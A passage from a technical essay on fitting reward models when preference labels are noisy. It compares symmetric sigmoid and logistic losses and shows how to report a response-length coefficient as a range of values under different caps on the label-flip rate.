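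Another option is to use a symmetric loss. Let z be the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses losses whose values at z and −z add up to a constant, such as the sigmoid loss, 1 / (1 + e^z). For each pair, the average sigmoid loss falls as the gap grows in the majority's direction. Rewards of 2t, t and 0 widen all three gaps at once as t increases, so this loss ranks our three responses correctly. It doesn't recover the size of the gaps, which the logistic loss can do when the labels are clean.

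In a test on pairs of handwritten digits, the larger digit had the higher reward and 40% of the labels were flipped at random. A model trained with the sigmoid loss ranked 68.8% of test pairs correctly, compared with 58.3% for the logistic loss. Nishimori and colleagues prove that their losses tolerate flip rates that are constant across pairs, and leave feature-dependent noise to future work. They also state a theorem implying that the ordinary logistic loss preserves the true order whenever the majority label for every pair is correct, but the three responses are a counterexample. The theorem's argument works if a model can score each pair independently, but a reward model has to score a pair by the difference between two rewards.

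### Reporting the length coefficient as a range

For length, errors are probably not equally likely in both directions, so a developer should start with the range that allows both flip rates to vary up to the cap. Take pairs that are equal apart from a length gap of 100 words, and suppose annotators pick the longer response 75% of the time. The fitted length coefficient is log(0.75/0.25), or 1.10 points per 100 words. Converting both ends of the range for p into log-odds gives a range for the real value of those 100 words:

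log((q − m) / (1 − q)) to log(q / (1 − m − q)).

There is no upper limit once m reaches 1 − q, because the longer response could then be better every time. The table gives the result under three assumptions about the errors.

| Highest flip rate | Either direction | Only towards the longer response | Equally likely in both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 0.96 to 1.61 | 0.96 to 1.10 | 1.10 to 1.47 |
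| 20% | 0.79 to 2.71 | 0.79 to 1.10 | 1.10 to 2.40 |
| 30% | 0.59 or more | 0.59 to 1.10 | 1.10 or more |
| 50% | 0 or more | 0 to 1.10 | 1.10 or more |

The last two columns imply opposite biases in the fitted coefficient. It overstates the value of length if errors are towards the longer response, and understates it if errors are equally likely in both directions. Chen and colleagues advise reporting optional assumptions separately from the main result, and a developer could report these two columns that way.

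Pairs with other length gaps can narrow the range, because Mondal and Wang require the model's probability to lie within the limits for every kind of item at once. If annotators pick the longer response 90% of the time when the gap is 200 words, a 10% cap means the real value of the extra length is at least 2.08 points, or 1.04 per 100 words. Combined with the pairs at 100 words, this narrows the range to between 1.04 and 1.61 points per 100 words. The calculation assumes that value is proportional to length and that the same cap holds at both gaps. The second assumption is doubtful, since annotators who overrate length err more often when the gap is larger, but their method also works with a cap that changes with the features.

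Few people will agree on one cap, so it makes sense to show results for several. *Misclassification in Difference-in-differences Models* (2022), which covers how to measure a policy's effect when records of who received it contain errors, treats the upper limit on misclassification as a sensitivity parameter, which readers can vary to see how the conclusion changes. For a reward model, a short report could read: "By the Bradley–Terry standard, 100 extra words are worth 0.96 to 1.61 points if annotators flip at most 10% of either kind of label. They could be worth nothing only if annotators flip at least 50% of the labels that should favour the shorter response." It should also specify which pairs the figures cover and what evidence supports the 10% cap.

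A range like this limits how large a length correction a developer can justify. With a 10% cap, the developer can subtract at most 0.14 points per 100 words from the fitted reward without undervaluing length, and with a 30% cap at most 0.51. Subtracting the full 1.10, which sets γ to zero, is justified only if annotators mislabel at least half of the pairs in which the shorter response is better.
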